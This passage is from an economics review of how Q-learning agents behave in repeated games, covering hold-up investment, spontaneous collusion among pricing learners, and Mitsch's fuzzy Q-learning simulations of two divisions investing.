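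Gale and colleagues disagree with Jehiel and Samet because the two models differ on whether the size of a gain matters. Jehiel and Samet's responder accepts nearly always once it has seen that accepting pays 1 and refusing pays 0. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that their own result disappears if responders switch completely at the slightest difference in payoff. At the temperature where Mitsch's runs end, a learner with Boltzmann exploration would behave more like the responders in Gale and colleagues' model, since a gain of 1 would hardly change its choices.

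### Populations that invest before they bargain

Other economists have studied the hold-up problem in populations whose members meet at random. Members look at a sample of past play and usually choose the best reply to it, but occasionally make a mistake. The economists look for "stochastically stable" outcomes, where the population spends nearly all its time when mistakes are very rare. These players know more than Q-learners do, since they can work out a best reply.

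In these models, partners bargain by each naming a demand. If the demands add up to no more than the available gain, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Any division can be an equilibrium, so a custom could in principle reward whoever invested.

Dawid and MacLeod, in *Hold-up and the Evolution of Investment and Bargaining Norms*, summarize two 2002 papers, one by Tröger and one by Ellingsen and Robles, in which only one side invests. In both, efficient investment survives because mistakes eventually lead the population to a custom that gives the investor nearly all of the gain. Investors then choose the efficient amount and have no better alternative, so the custom lasts.

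Tröger took this as support for the idea that people reward each other according to their contributions. In an earlier version of their paper, Dawid and MacLeod object that the investor gets nearly everything even if the investment adds little.

If both parties have to invest, neither can have nearly all of the gain. Dawid and MacLeod let every player choose high or low investment, and assume that partners with equal productivity split the gain equally. They find no stable bargaining custom if investment always works. When everybody chooses high investment, nobody sees how a high investor and a low investor would divide a gain, so beliefs about that division drift until some players think that low investment would earn them more.

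A small chance that an investment fails changes this, because unequal partners now meet regularly. The stable custom is then an equal split, even between partners who invested different amounts. Hold-up models usually assume an equal split, and it brings the hold-up problem back.

In an invented example, two high investors produce 12, a mixed pair 5 and two low investors 4, and high investment costs 3. If everybody invests, each earns half of 12 minus the cost of 3, which is 3, and switching to low investment would bring only 2.5. If nobody invests, each earns 2, and investing alone would bring −0.5. Both are equilibria, and the first is better for everyone. But investing is worthwhile only if at least 83% of possible partners are highly productive. Failures affecting 17% of the population can therefore end high investment, while ending low investment takes lucky successes among 83%.

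Learning therefore selects low investment. When investments reinforce each other, Dawid and MacLeod's condition for this outcome is that the cost of investing exceeds half of what each player would gain, before costs, if everybody invested. Here that gain is 6 − 2 = 4, so low investment is stable at any cost above 2, although high investment is efficient up to a cost of 4.

Letting players look for another partner improves their incentives, but it can destroy the custom. If the search takes little time, a productive player who meets an unproductive one may wait for a more productive partner.

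### Same opponent, no memory

Jehiel and Samet's players face the same opponents in every round, but they assign values only to moves within a single round and care only about that round's payoff. The investor has one value for investing, whatever the partner did in the previous round, so the investor cannot play the grim trigger strategy.

Roth and Erev's players also choose among strategies for one round. In the simulations that mimic laboratory experiments, they change partners every round. Roth and Erev expect that players who keep meeting the same opponent will need a larger set of strategies. Dawid and MacLeod's players leave the population after trading.

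Mitsch's divisions invest at the same time, whereas the convergence proofs require players to move in turn and see earlier moves. The divisions also cannot refuse offers, so the slow learning of responders cannot arise. They still have to learn how much to invest against a partner who remembers their last investment and is learning too.

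## Theory: two Q-learners in a repeated game

Q-learners with one-period memory can punish each other's behavior in the last round. This makes them harder to analyze mathematically, because each learner's best reaction depends on how the other reacts, and both reactions keep changing.

### One learner, then two

Watkins and Dayan's guarantee is for a single learner with a finite table and bounded rewards, in surroundings that never change. If it keeps trying everything and its learning rate shrinks at the right pace, its Q-values converge with probability 1 to the correct values, which satisfy

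$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \delta \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rates fall at the right pace if, for each entry in the Q-table, they add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

An opponent who reacts to the previous round by a fixed rule is part of the learner's environment, so Q-learning finds a best reply to that rule. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, point out that this guarantee no longer holds when all players are learning.

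The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects alone earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. After a round of mutual cooperation, the value of defecting to a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 depends on the opponent. It is 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 against an opponent who responds to any defection by defecting forever, and 40 against one who always cooperates. Cooperating now is worth 30 against the first opponent and 39 against the second, so the learner should cooperate with the first and defect against the second. But it has only one cell for the value of defecting in this state, and a few updates can turn the opponent from one type into the other.

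Shrinking the learning rate, as the theorem demands, would not help. It would make the learner slower to notice that the opponent had changed.

### Strategies that are best replies to themselves

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) avoid the problem of learning against a changing opponent by having the players take turns learning. One player learns a best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed, and then they swap roles, so each turn is a one-learner problem. The process can settle only where each strategy is a best reply to the other.

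With one-period memory there are four situations and two moves in each, which makes 16 strategies. Usui and Ueda checked whether each is a best reply to itself. Only three pass over a range of discount factors. The table shows them next to tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move (C is cooperate, D is defect).

| Last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
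|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | D | C | C | C |
| Only the opponent defected | D | D | D | D |
| Only the player defected | D | D | D | C |
| Both defected | D | D | C | D |

Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 3 or 4 and changes it after earning 0 or 1. Two such players respond to a defection with one round of mutual defection and then return to cooperation.

Always defecting is a best reply to itself at any discount factor, since cooperating against it costs 1 and changes nothing. For grim trigger, the test comes after mutual cooperation. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), while defecting brings 4 once and 1 in every later round:

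$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac13$$

A player who defects against win-stay lose-shift earns 4, then 1, and is back at 3 from the third round on. Only the first two rounds matter for the comparison:

$$3 + 3\delta \ge 4 + \delta \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac12$$

It needs more patience because its punishment lasts a single round.

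Tit-for-tat fails because it prescribes cooperation in one of the first two rows of the table and defection in the other, although the player is in the same position in both. The player has just cooperated in each row, so an opponent playing tit-for-tat will cooperate next, whatever it did itself. Both moves can be best only if they are equally good, which with these payoffs requires a discount factor of exactly 1/3.

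A Q-table ranks the moves in all four situations, including those that settled play never reaches. If all four rankings are correct against the opponent's actual strategy, the pair is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Usui and Ueda note that the three surviving strategies were already known to be subgame-perfect. This link also holds for longer finite memories if the players start from a suitable situation, according to *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021).

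The following figures are new calculations for two of Mitsch's divisions in the equal-cost case. If each division chooses only between investing 10 and investing 4, grim trigger again needs a discount factor of about 0.53 to sustain investment of 10. Win-stay lose-shift cannot sustain it at any discount factor, because a division that deviates to 4 gains 6.75 at once and loses only 6 in the single round of punishment that follows.

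A harsher one-round punishment does work. Under one such rule, both divisions invest 10 after any round in which both invested 10 or both invested nothing, and invest nothing after any other round. Each division earns 33.3 in the punishment round, and the rule is subgame-perfect for discount factors of about 0.41 or higher. Following it requires only one period of memory, so short memory does not by itself rule out first-best investment.

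### Equilibria under constant exploration

We cannot tell from the equilibria alone which one the learners will reach. In *Simple reinforcement learning agents*, Kimbrough and Lu (2005) ran an early test with one-period memory and a discount factor of 0.95. Mutual cooperation paid 3 and cooperating alone paid 0. Defecting alone paid 3 + *d* and mutual defection 3 − *d*, for various values of *d*. By Usui and Ueda's formulas, grim trigger is an equilibrium above a discount factor of 1/2, and win-stay lose-shift is never an equilibrium. Neither result depends on *d*, yet mutual cooperation ranged from 0% to 43% of play over the last 100 of 200,000 rounds, depending on *d* and the exploration rule. It was most common when *d* was around 1.75 to 2.

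Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, offer a way to predict such outcomes. In their model, both players learn and explore at constant rates forever, on the grounds that a program in a changing market has to keep exploring. Play therefore never settles permanently on one of the 256 possible pairs of strategies, and they ask what share of the time it spends in each.

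They proved that, if the learning rate is low enough, play keeps returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some opposing strategy. They conjecture that the share of time spent at each pair also settles to a value that does not depend on the starting Q-tables. The proof gives an explicit limit for the learning rate, which is below 0.0004 for every discount factor they simulated. Their main simulations use learning rates of 0.1 to 0.2, which the proof does not cover, so the evidence at those rates comes only from the simulations.

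Their prediction comes from how easily chance can push learners out of an equilibrium. A learner changes strategy when a run of misleading rewards reverses the order of two Q-values, which is most likely where the two are closest. Here are the gaps between the Q-values of the better and worse moves for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, at a discount factor of 0.9 and ignoring exploration.

| Last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
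|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 17 | 0.8 |
| One defected | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Meylahn and Schäfer predict mostly cooperative play when the smallest gap under win-stay lose-shift is larger than the smallest gap under always defecting. For these payoffs, the first gap is 2δ − 1 and the second is 1. The prediction is therefore mostly defection for any discount factor δ below 1, even though win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2.

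For a general prisoner's dilemma, where *T* is the payoff from defecting alone, *R* from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection and *S* from cooperating alone, the critical discount factor is

$$\delta^c = \frac{2(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\varepsilon)\left[2(R-P)+\varepsilon(P+S-R-T)\right]}$$

If the payoff were 3.5 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation and 0.5 instead of 1 for mutual defection, the critical value at an exploration rate of 0.1 would be 0.42. The critical value rises with the exploration rate.

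They tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, running each from ten starting tables for 200 million rounds. They measured its accuracy with the macro F1, where a perfect score is 1 and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. Most scores were between 0.85 and 0.95. Averaged over payoffs and discount factors, the score was 0.91 to 0.92 at every combination of learning and exploration rates.

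The formula is better at predicting when mutual defection will take up most of the time (about 0.95) than when mutual cooperation will (0.6 to 0.7). Near the boundary, one learner cooperates while the other defects much of the time, and they swap roles so that each takes both about equally often. Defection stops dominating at the boundary, but full cooperation may not follow.

Grim trigger hardly ever appeared, even where it is an equilibrium. One accidental defection during exploration starts mutual defection, which ends only when both players cooperate by accident in the same round, about once in 400 rounds at an exploration rate of 0.1. Two players using win-stay lose-shift recover in two rounds. Economists like grim trigger because it makes calculations easy, but it seems a poor prediction of what learners who keep exploring will do.

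This evidence concerns the very long run, far beyond Mitsch's 1,100 rounds. At low learning and exploration rates, even 200 million rounds were too few to remove the effect of the starting Q-table, and the formula's score fell to 0.82 when both rates were 0.025.

### When exploration stops too early

Most simulations let exploration fade out, so the Q-table eventually effectively stops changing. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) examines whether such a table is an equilibrium for any number of firms that set prices and remember the last round's prices.

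They call a set of Q-tables a fixed point if the update rule leaves them unchanged when every firm takes the action it rates highest. They prove that, at a fixed point, the Q-value of each firm's preferred action equals what the firm will earn if everyone keeps following these tables.

The other cells can be badly wrong, because a firm that never undercuts its rivals never updates its value for undercutting. A fixed point therefore need not be an equilibrium. Chica and colleagues add a sufficient condition for equilibrium. In each situation, each possible price has a total equal to this round's profit plus δ times the learned value of the situation that would follow. If each firm's preferred price gives the highest total in every situation, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every situation onward. Someone who knows the profit function can check this from outside the learning process,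 and the tests on frozen policies are based on this idea.

They then work out when firms lock in a price above the competitive one. Two conditions have to hold when exploration ends:

- Each firm rates the high price above all others, both in the current situation and after a round in which everyone charged it.
- After such a round, no firm values any other price at more than π/(1 − δ), where π is the profit from everyone charging the high price. This is what charging it forever is worth.

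From then on, every firm charges the high price. Both conditions require only that undercutting have a low value in the Q-tables, so they can hold even when undercutting would be profitable.

Suppose all Q-values start at zero and the firms happen to pick the high price in every exploratory round. The Q-value of the high price grows, while the value of undercutting stays at zero because neither firm has tried it. Once exploration stops, both firms therefore keep choosing the high price. Chica and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability. Their lower bound covers only this one path, and for two firms with 15 prices each it is at most 1 in 50,625, so it shows that lock-in is possible but gives little information about how often it happens. The same argument works for the competitive price if it brings a positive profit, so chance choices during exploration can lock in competition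 too.

Whether the result is rational depends on what the tables prescribe after a deviation. If they prescribe the high price in every situation, nothing deters a rival from undercutting, and the outcome is an equilibrium only if the high price is already an equilibrium of the single round. If they prescribe the high price after mutual high prices and the competitive price otherwise, the firms are playing grim trigger, which is subgame-perfect when they are patient enough. An observer who sees only the prices cannot tell the two cases apart. An investment of 10 by both of Mitsch's divisions would be ambiguous in the same way.

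### Coupling: cooperation without threats

Learners with no memory can also keep cooperating while they continue to explore. Banchio and Mantegazza studied two of them in a game where each player has 2 dollars and decides whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With *g* = 1.8, both earn 3.6 if both contribute and 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor earns 1.8 and the other earns 3.8, so keeping the money earns a player more whatever the other does.

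In simulations with an exploration rate of 0.1, the learners mostly kept their money when *g* was low. When it was high they contributed most of the time, in irregular cycles that go roughly like this:

1. Both contribute. Now and then one of them keeps the money by accident, earns 3.8, and raises its estimate for keeping.
2. After enough accidents, keeping looks better to learner A, which switches.
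3. Learner B now earns only 1.8 from contributing. Its estimate for contributing falls quickly, and it switches too.
4. Both earn 2, and their estimates for keeping fall. They hardly ever contribute now, so their estimates for contributing barely move and still reflect the time when both contributed.
5. Contributing looks better again, and both return to it at nearly the same time.

The two learners explore independently, but their estimates move together because each one's reward depends on what the other does. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. As a result, a learner rarely contributes while the other keeps the money, which is the outcome they would learn the most from.

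To analyze the cycles they replaced the random, step-by-step updates with a smooth process in continuous time. For learners that start with identical estimates, coupling is possible only if the exploration rate is below

$$\underline{\varepsilon}(g) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

At *g* = 1.8, the threshold exploration rate for coupling is about 0.67, far above the rates researchers normally use. At an exploration rate of 0.1, coupling becomes possible once *g* exceeds about 1.1. Coupled learners cooperate at least half of the time. Even when the exploration rate is below the threshold, some starting estimates lead to steady defection. Learners that start with different estimates behave chaotically, but their average behavior in simulations was similar.

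Coupling depends on the learners updating their estimates for unused actions much more slowly than for used ones. If a learner could also calculate what each unused action would have earned, and updated all its estimates at the same speed, it would learn to keep the money. This requires knowing the payoffs, and Q-learning is designed to work without that knowledge.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, dispute that such cooperation lasts. They analyze the step-by-step process directly, for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition. Without exploration, memoryless learners can get stuck at any outcome in which both take the same action. With a small constant exploration rate, a single exploratory move can start the learners on a path from any cooperative resting point toward the Nash equilibrium, but it takes at least two exploratory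 moves to leave the Nash equilibrium. As the exploration rate approaches zero, the learners spend nearly all their time at the Nash equilibrium.

Learners can take a long time to reach this limit. In their simulations, that time grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor, partly because the update credits an exploratory move with future earnings it did nothing to produce. For example, if a learner in the prisoner's dilemma defects every round, earns 1 each time, and has a discount factor of 0.9, defecting is worth 10 to it. If it cooperates while exploring, it earns 0, but the update adds 0.9 × 10 = 9. With a learning rate of 0.5, an estimate of 2 for cooperating would rise to 5.5. In pricing games, exploration inflates the estimates for very low prices in the same way. A firm that wins all the customers at such a price earns less than it estimated and abandons the price. Both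 firms then jump back to higher prices, and the price war starts again.

The two analyses are mostly compatible because they take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza hold exploration fixed and let the learning steps become tiny, while Xu and Zhao hold the learning rate fixed and let exploration become rare. Xu and Zhao's result also does not cover Boltzmann exploration, the rule in Mitsch's runs. Under that rule, learners rarely try defection once they estimate its value to be low, which protects cooperation. Xu and Zhao cite a 2024 result by Arthur Dolgopolov that, under this rule, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive in the long run even without memory.

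### What the learner can observe

Researchers usually choose the learner's state, such as last round's prices, for convenience. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) shows that this choice can determine whether learners are able to settle on the equilibrium of the one-round game.

Possnig studies actor-critic Q-learning, in which a program keeps an explicit strategy and gradually moves it toward the action with the highest estimated value. If those estimates are accurate enough and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the strategies follow a differential equation in which each player moves toward a best reply. Learners reach a stable equilibrium with positive probability and never settle on an unstable one, where small disturbances grow.

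Playing the single-round equilibrium in every situation is not always stable. In Possnig's example, two firms choose quantities, and the market price turns out either high or low. A larger total quantity makes the low price more likely. The firms condition their quantities on one of two kinds of information:

- **Last round's price.** The firms can learn the single-round equilibrium if it is stable when they simply keep replying to each other's latest quantity. With two identical firms, this means that a firm's best reply changes by less than one unit when the other's quantity changes by one.
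- **A switching signal.** The situation is called A or B. It stays the same after a high price and flips after a low one. The single-round equilibrium can then be unstable even if it passes the first test.

To see why the signal matters, suppose both firms happen to produce slightly more in B than in A, so that B is slightly less profitable. In A, each firm cuts its quantity to avoid a low price, which would lead to B. In B, each firm raises its quantity to get a low price, which would lead back to A, so the small difference grows. If the firms condition on last round's price instead, trying to avoid the worse situation pushes their quantities in the same direction in both situations, and the difference does not reinforce itself.

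With the switching signal, the firms can end up producing little in A and punishing each other with large quantities in B. In one of Possnig's simulations, learners that started close to the single-round equilibrium moved toward a collusive equilibrium of this kind.

Mitsch's divisions condition on last round's investments, which resembles the first case, and a division's best reply changes by only 1/11 of a unit when its partner's investment changes by one. By analogy, the divisions should be able to learn the second-best investment. But Possnig's proof does not cover plain or fuzzy Q-tables, and it requires some randomness in how situations follow one another. The proof also allows other stable equilibria besides the single-round one, and which one the agents reach can then depend on the starting point and on chance in early exploration.

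## Simulations of investment by two Q-learning divisions

In January 2023 Mitsch tested whether two Q-learning divisions learn the second-best investment, with discount factors from 0 to 0.9. Myopic divisions invested close to the second-best amount. When both divisions had the same costs, patient ones invested nearly the first-best amount on average. When costs differed, the patient buyer invested less than the second-best amount, which one would not expect from either the single-round game or the buyer's patience.

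### How a fuzzy Q-learner picks an investment

An ordinary Q-table needs a row for every situation, which is impractical when last round's investments can be any two numbers between 0 and 50. Fuzzy Q-learning, which Glorennec proposed in 1994, keeps rows for a few reference situations and interpolates between them. Mitsch uses the reference points 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50 for each division's last investment, which gives 25 reference situations, called fuzzy rules. Each rule stores a Q-value for each of 11 investments, from 0 to 50 in steps of 5, so a division has 275 Q-values, all initially zero.

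An investment between two reference points belongs partly to both. For example, a previous investment of 10 counts as 80% "12.5" and 20% "0". This partial membership is what "fuzzy" refers to, and Mitsch defends it in the sequel by arguing that people think more in loose categories such as "low" and "very high" than in numbers.

Suppose the divisions have equal costs, the supplier invested 10 in the last round and the buyer invested 5. Four rules then apply to some degree. Each rule's weight is the product of its two degrees of membership, and the four weights add up to 1. For each rule, the supplier uses Boltzmann exploration to draw one of the 11 stored investments, and it then invests the weighted average of the four draws.

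| Rule (supplier's last, buyer's last) | Weight | Investment drawn | Adds to the investment | Q-value after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 2.34 |
| 0, 12.5 | 0.08 | 15 | 1.2 | 1.56 |
| 12.5, 0 | 0.48 | 10 | 4.8 | 9.36 |
| 12.5, 12.5 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 6.24 |

The supplier invests 6. If the buyer, by the same procedure, invests 2, they trade (40 + 6 + 2)/12 = 4 units and earn a margin of 96. The supplier gets half, 48, and pays 9 for its investment, leaving a profit of 39.

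Now the supplier updates the four Q-values it used. With *w*<sub>i</sub> for the weight of rule *i*, *a*<sub>i</sub> for the investment it drew there, and *Q* for the weighted average of the four old Q-values, the update is

$$q[i,a_i] \;\leftarrow\; q[i,a_i] + w_i\,\alpha\left(r + \delta\sum_j w_j(s')\max_k q[j,k] \;-\; Q\right)$$

The sum is the estimated value of the next situation, which is also a weighted average over rules. In the first round every old Q-value is zero, so the expression in parentheses equals the profit, 39. Multiplying by the learning rate of 0.5 gives 19.5, and each rule's update is 19.5 times its weight. The update for the rule with weight 0.48 is 9.36.

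Blending can credit one investment with profit that another earned. The last rule in the table drew an investment of 0, but its Q-value for 0 went up because of a profit that the supplier earned by investing 6. Blending also slows learning. The weighted average of the new Q-values is 6.9, so the estimate has moved 18% of the way to 39, instead of the 50% one would expect from a learning rate of 0.5. It would move the full 50% only if last round's investments fell exactly on a reference situation, and 12.5% if they fell midway between four of them.

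*A Novel Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Pursuit-Evasion Game* (2025) still uses this method for agents that chase or flee from each other. Each agent draws an action under each rule from a Boltzmann distribution and blends the draws into the action it takes.

### What the divisions know and how long they play

A division never learns its partner's profit function or the expected price in the market where its partner trades. The negotiation reveals other facts, such as the partner's costs, but these are used only to set the quantity. The learning formula uses only a division's own profit and both divisions' investments from the last round. The divisions therefore observe each other's investments one round late, and they could not react to each other otherwise. Mitsch, however, introduces reinforcement learning as a method for agents that cannot directly observe their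 opponents' actions.

Each run has 1,000 rounds for learning, followed by 100 for measuring the outcome. Mitsch ran every setting 10,000 times, starting each run from a random situation. The settings combine five pairs of cost parameters, nine values of the supplier's share Γ, ten discount factors, three levels of price volatility and three exploration rules, for a total of 4,050 combinations. The exploration rules are Boltzmann, epsilon-greedy and upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to each Q-value. The bonus is large for investments the learner has rarely tried and shrinks as it tries them more.

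Some arithmetic suggests that whether 1,000 rounds are enough depends on how patient the learners are. Mitsch reports that preliminary simulations converged within that time, and that a run ends whether or not a division has visited every combination, because limited experience is part of what the study is meant to capture. The weights in a round add up to 1, so 1,000 rounds amount to about 3.6 full updates for each of the 275 Q-values if they are spread evenly. A myopic learner needs about 4 updates per Q-value, but a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 needs 45. Learners concentrate on the situations and investments that look good, so the important Q-values get many more updates than the average one, but the rest of a patient learner's table must be far from its final values.

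### The main results

These are the results with Boltzmann exploration and constant prices. In the unequal case the supplier has the high investment cost and a share of 0.1. Numbers in parentheses are standard deviations.

| | Second-best | First-best | Myopic learners (δ = 0) | Patient learners (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs: investment of each division | 4 | 10 | 5.04 (0.43) | 9.59 (3.17) |
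| Equal costs: firm's profit | 88 | 100 | 87.9 (1.31) | 93.5 (5.14) |
| Unequal costs: supplier's investment | 0.74 | 10 | 1.93 (0.52) | 1.42 (1.35) |
| Unequal costs: buyer's investment | 33.33 | 50 | 32.85 (3.47) | 26.94 (8.54) |
| Unequal costs: firm's profit | 135.8 | 166.7 | 136.9 (4.21) | 127.5 (13.43) |

Mitsch writes that when costs are equal, myopic divisions invest only about as much as in the classic hold-up problem, while patient ones "invest optimally". When costs are unequal, the firm does better with myopic divisions than with patient ones.

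### Myopic learners never stop exploring

Myopic divisions with equal costs invest 5.04, about a quarter more than the second-best level of 4, but the firm earns 87.9, slightly less than the second-best profit. This is odd because a bit more investment by both divisions should raise the firm's profit. If both invested exactly 5.04 in every round, the firm would earn 91.8.

Investments that vary from round to round could explain the missing 3.9. Investment costs rise with the square of the amount, so a division that alternates between 2 and 8 pays more than one that always invests 5. For the firm to lose 3.9 this way, each division's investment would need a standard deviation of about 3.1 across rounds. The 0.43 in the table is compatible with this because it describes averages over the last 100 rounds. Averaging independent swings of 3.1 over 100 rounds leaves a standard deviation of only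 about 0.3, and differences between runs can account for the rest.

Mitsch's temperature settings explain the swings. The temperature in round *t* is 12,487.5/(248.75 + *t*), which is 50 at the start, 10 in round 1,000 and still 9.3 in round 1,100. Mitsch notes in a footnote that it never reaches zero, and only the epsilon-greedy rule has its exploration set to zero for the last 100 rounds. At a temperature of 10, profit differences of a few units barely affect a learner's choices, and the differences here are that small. Against a partner who invests 5, a division that invests 0 or 10 instead of 5 loses only about 4 or 8 a round.

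So the quantal response equilibrium is a better benchmark for these learners than the stage-game equilibrium. In it, every player chooses better actions more often, but not always, and takes the other players' noise into account. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves that the interior resting points of a smoothed version of Q-learning with positive exploration are exactly these equilibria. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, had found that such learners settle at points that generally differ from the Nash equilibria. Some games also had extra resting points that correspond to no Nash equilibrium and disappear as exploration decreases.

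The table below compares the myopic learners with three candidate benchmarks. The quantal response figures are new calculations. They assume that both divisions know the average profit from each of the 11 stored investments and choose among them by the Boltzmann rule at a temperature of 10.

| Average investment | Second-best | Equilibrium with steps of 5 | Quantal response equilibrium | Myopic learners |
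|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, each division | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 5.04 |
| Unequal costs, supplier | 0.74 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.93 |
| Unequal costs, buyer | 33.3 | 35 | 33.3 | 32.85 |

With equal costs, the coarse steps and the noise both predict about 5, so that case cannot distinguish them. With unequal costs, steps of 5 alone would leave the supplier investing nothing, but it invests almost 2. Noise raises its average because its best investment is close to zero and it cannot invest less than zero. The calculation ignores blending, so the close match is partly luck, but noise of this size can account for most of the excess over the second-best.

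Mitsch offers a different explanation in the sequel, which adds a second buyer. Divisions begin without any knowledge, invest moderately and then slowly reduce their investments, so they end up a little above the second-best. But Mitsch also reports that investments end at the same slightly elevated level wherever they start, so the starting point cannot explain why they end too high. Exploration that never stops is an explanation consistent with this result.

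Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, later tested commercial language models in a hold-up game. The seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Each game was played once, and the prompts gave the full rules. Across 864 games in which the buyer remained free to name a price afterward, no seller adapted. One explained: "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." When the buyer held an option to purchase at $15,000 and could not renegotiate, the seller adapted in all 288 games. Pairs of people in an earlier laboratory experiment invested 41.5% of the time without any contract. The language models reach the subgame-perfect outcome by reasoning from the rules, which Mitsch's learners cannot do. Because each game was played only once, the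 results don't show whether such agents would cooperate over many rounds.

### Patient learners with equal costs

The average investment of 9.59 is close to the first-best, but the runs varied widely. Mitsch reports a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.17, which implies that only about a quarter of the run averages fell between 9 and 11 and about 7% were below 5. Constant investments of 9.59 would have earned the firm 99.9, but it actually earned 93.5, less than half of the way from the second-best profit of 88 to the first-best profit of 100. Profits were also skewed, with a tail of runs that earned much less than the rest.

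Still, patient learners invest about twice as much as myopic ones, perhaps because the threat of punishment sustains cooperation. Their discount factor of 0.9 is well above the 0.62 that a grim trigger needs when investments come in steps of 5, so investing 10 in every round is compatible with subgame perfection in the repeated game. But it is unclear whether these learners would have punished a cut in investment, because Mitsch never made one division cut its investment to see how the other would respond. Mitsch also did not calculate whether either division could have gained from a cut.

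Fuzzy memory also makes a grim trigger hard to represent. A grim trigger treats investments of 10 and 9 as completely different events, but a fuzzy learner's settled reply changes gradually with last round's investments, because the weights of its rules do. Small cuts in investment therefore bring small replies, and one can work out how strong those replies would have to be to deter the cuts. The following figures are new calculations.

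Suppose both divisions invest 10. A division that invests one unit less saves 5 in costs and loses 2.5 from its share of the margin, so it gains about 2.5. If its partner then cuts by one unit in the next round, the division loses 2.5, which is worth only 2.25 today at a discount factor of 0.9. To deter the first cut, the partner would have to cut by at least 1.11 units for every unit, but if both divisions respond this way, each cut leads to a larger one until investment collapses. The remaining exploration moves investments by several units a round, so such cuts keep happening.

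At investments of 8, a weaker threat is enough: each division needs to cut its investment by only about 0.8 units for every unit the other cuts, and slips then fade. Learners could therefore use mild, gradual threats to sustain investment clearly above the second-best, but could hardly sustain the first-best in every round. This makes the threat explanation possible but doesn't favor it.

The other possible explanation is that patient learners get stuck. Chica and colleagues' lower bound on the chance of lock-in rises when the learned values are large compared with the temperature. Their theorem covers ordinary Q-tables, not fuzzy ones, but it is easy to compare the learned values with the temperature in Mitsch's settings.

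After ten full updates, a myopic learner values an investment that earns about 46 a round at 46. A patient learner also counts future rounds, so it values the same investment at about 184, and that value is still rising. Around round 375, when the temperature is 20, the myopic learner chooses this investment over an untried one, whose Q-value is still zero, at odds of about 10 to 1. For the patient learner the odds are about 10,000 to 1, so it has practically stopped trying anything new, even though both learners follow the same temperature schedule.

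On this account, patient divisions settle on an investment that happened to earn well early on, when the partner was still investing at random and averaging 25. Against such a partner, investing 0, 5 or 10 earns between 93 and 101 a round, and investing 15 still earns 82. Those rounds give a learner little reason to prefer 5 to 10, and it may not learn later that 5 is better.

The stuck-learner account fits the wide spread between runs better than the threat account, at least if threats would push most pairs toward similar investments. There is no direct evidence for either account. Forcing one division to cut its investment could distinguish them, because only the threat account predicts that the partner will punish the cut.

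### The buyer who invests too little

With unequal costs, the patient buyer invests 26.94 on average, below the second-best level of 33.33. Mitsch calls foresight "usually a positive learning characteristic" and asks what causes the negative effect, but does not identify the mechanism. Rational players have no reason to invest less when they are patient here, since patience lets them sustain investments above the second-best level.

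The shortfall remains unexplained. There are at least four hypotheses, and the calculations behind them are new.

- **Getting stuck early.** A Q-value that starts at zero rises if the investment makes a profit and falls if it makes a loss. If a patient learner settles on one of the investments that made a profit in the early, random rounds, its average should lie somewhere inside the range of profitable investments. The table below shows these ranges.
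- **Too little time.** The buyer earns about 115 a round, so its Q-values have to climb from zero to about 1,150. Most of them cannot get there in 1,000 rounds, and the ranking of investments may still depend on which ones it has updated most often.
- **Weak incentives.** If the supplier invests 1.42, the buyer's best reply is about 34. Investing 26.94 instead costs it only 2.2 a round out of 117. A small error in the estimates is enough to hide that.
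- **A low-investment equilibrium.** Constant investments of 1.42 and 26.94 would give the supplier 18.6 and the buyer 114.8. Both amounts exceed what the divisions can guarantee themselves, so the folk theorem allows such an outcome, but it gives no reason why learners should end up at this one.

| | Investments that make a profit against a partner choosing at random | Middle of that range | Patient learners' average |
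|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, each division | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | 9.59 |
| Unequal costs, supplier | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 1.42 |
| Unequal costs, buyer | 0 to 50 | 25 | 26.94 |

The first hypothesis would explain both puzzles. If it is right, investment rises above the rational amount when that amount is near the bottom of the profitable range, as with equal costs, and falls below it when that amount is in the upper half, as with the buyer. It would also explain why the patient buyer's results vary so much more between runs than the myopic buyer's. However, the evidence is only three averages, and the first two hypotheses overlap.

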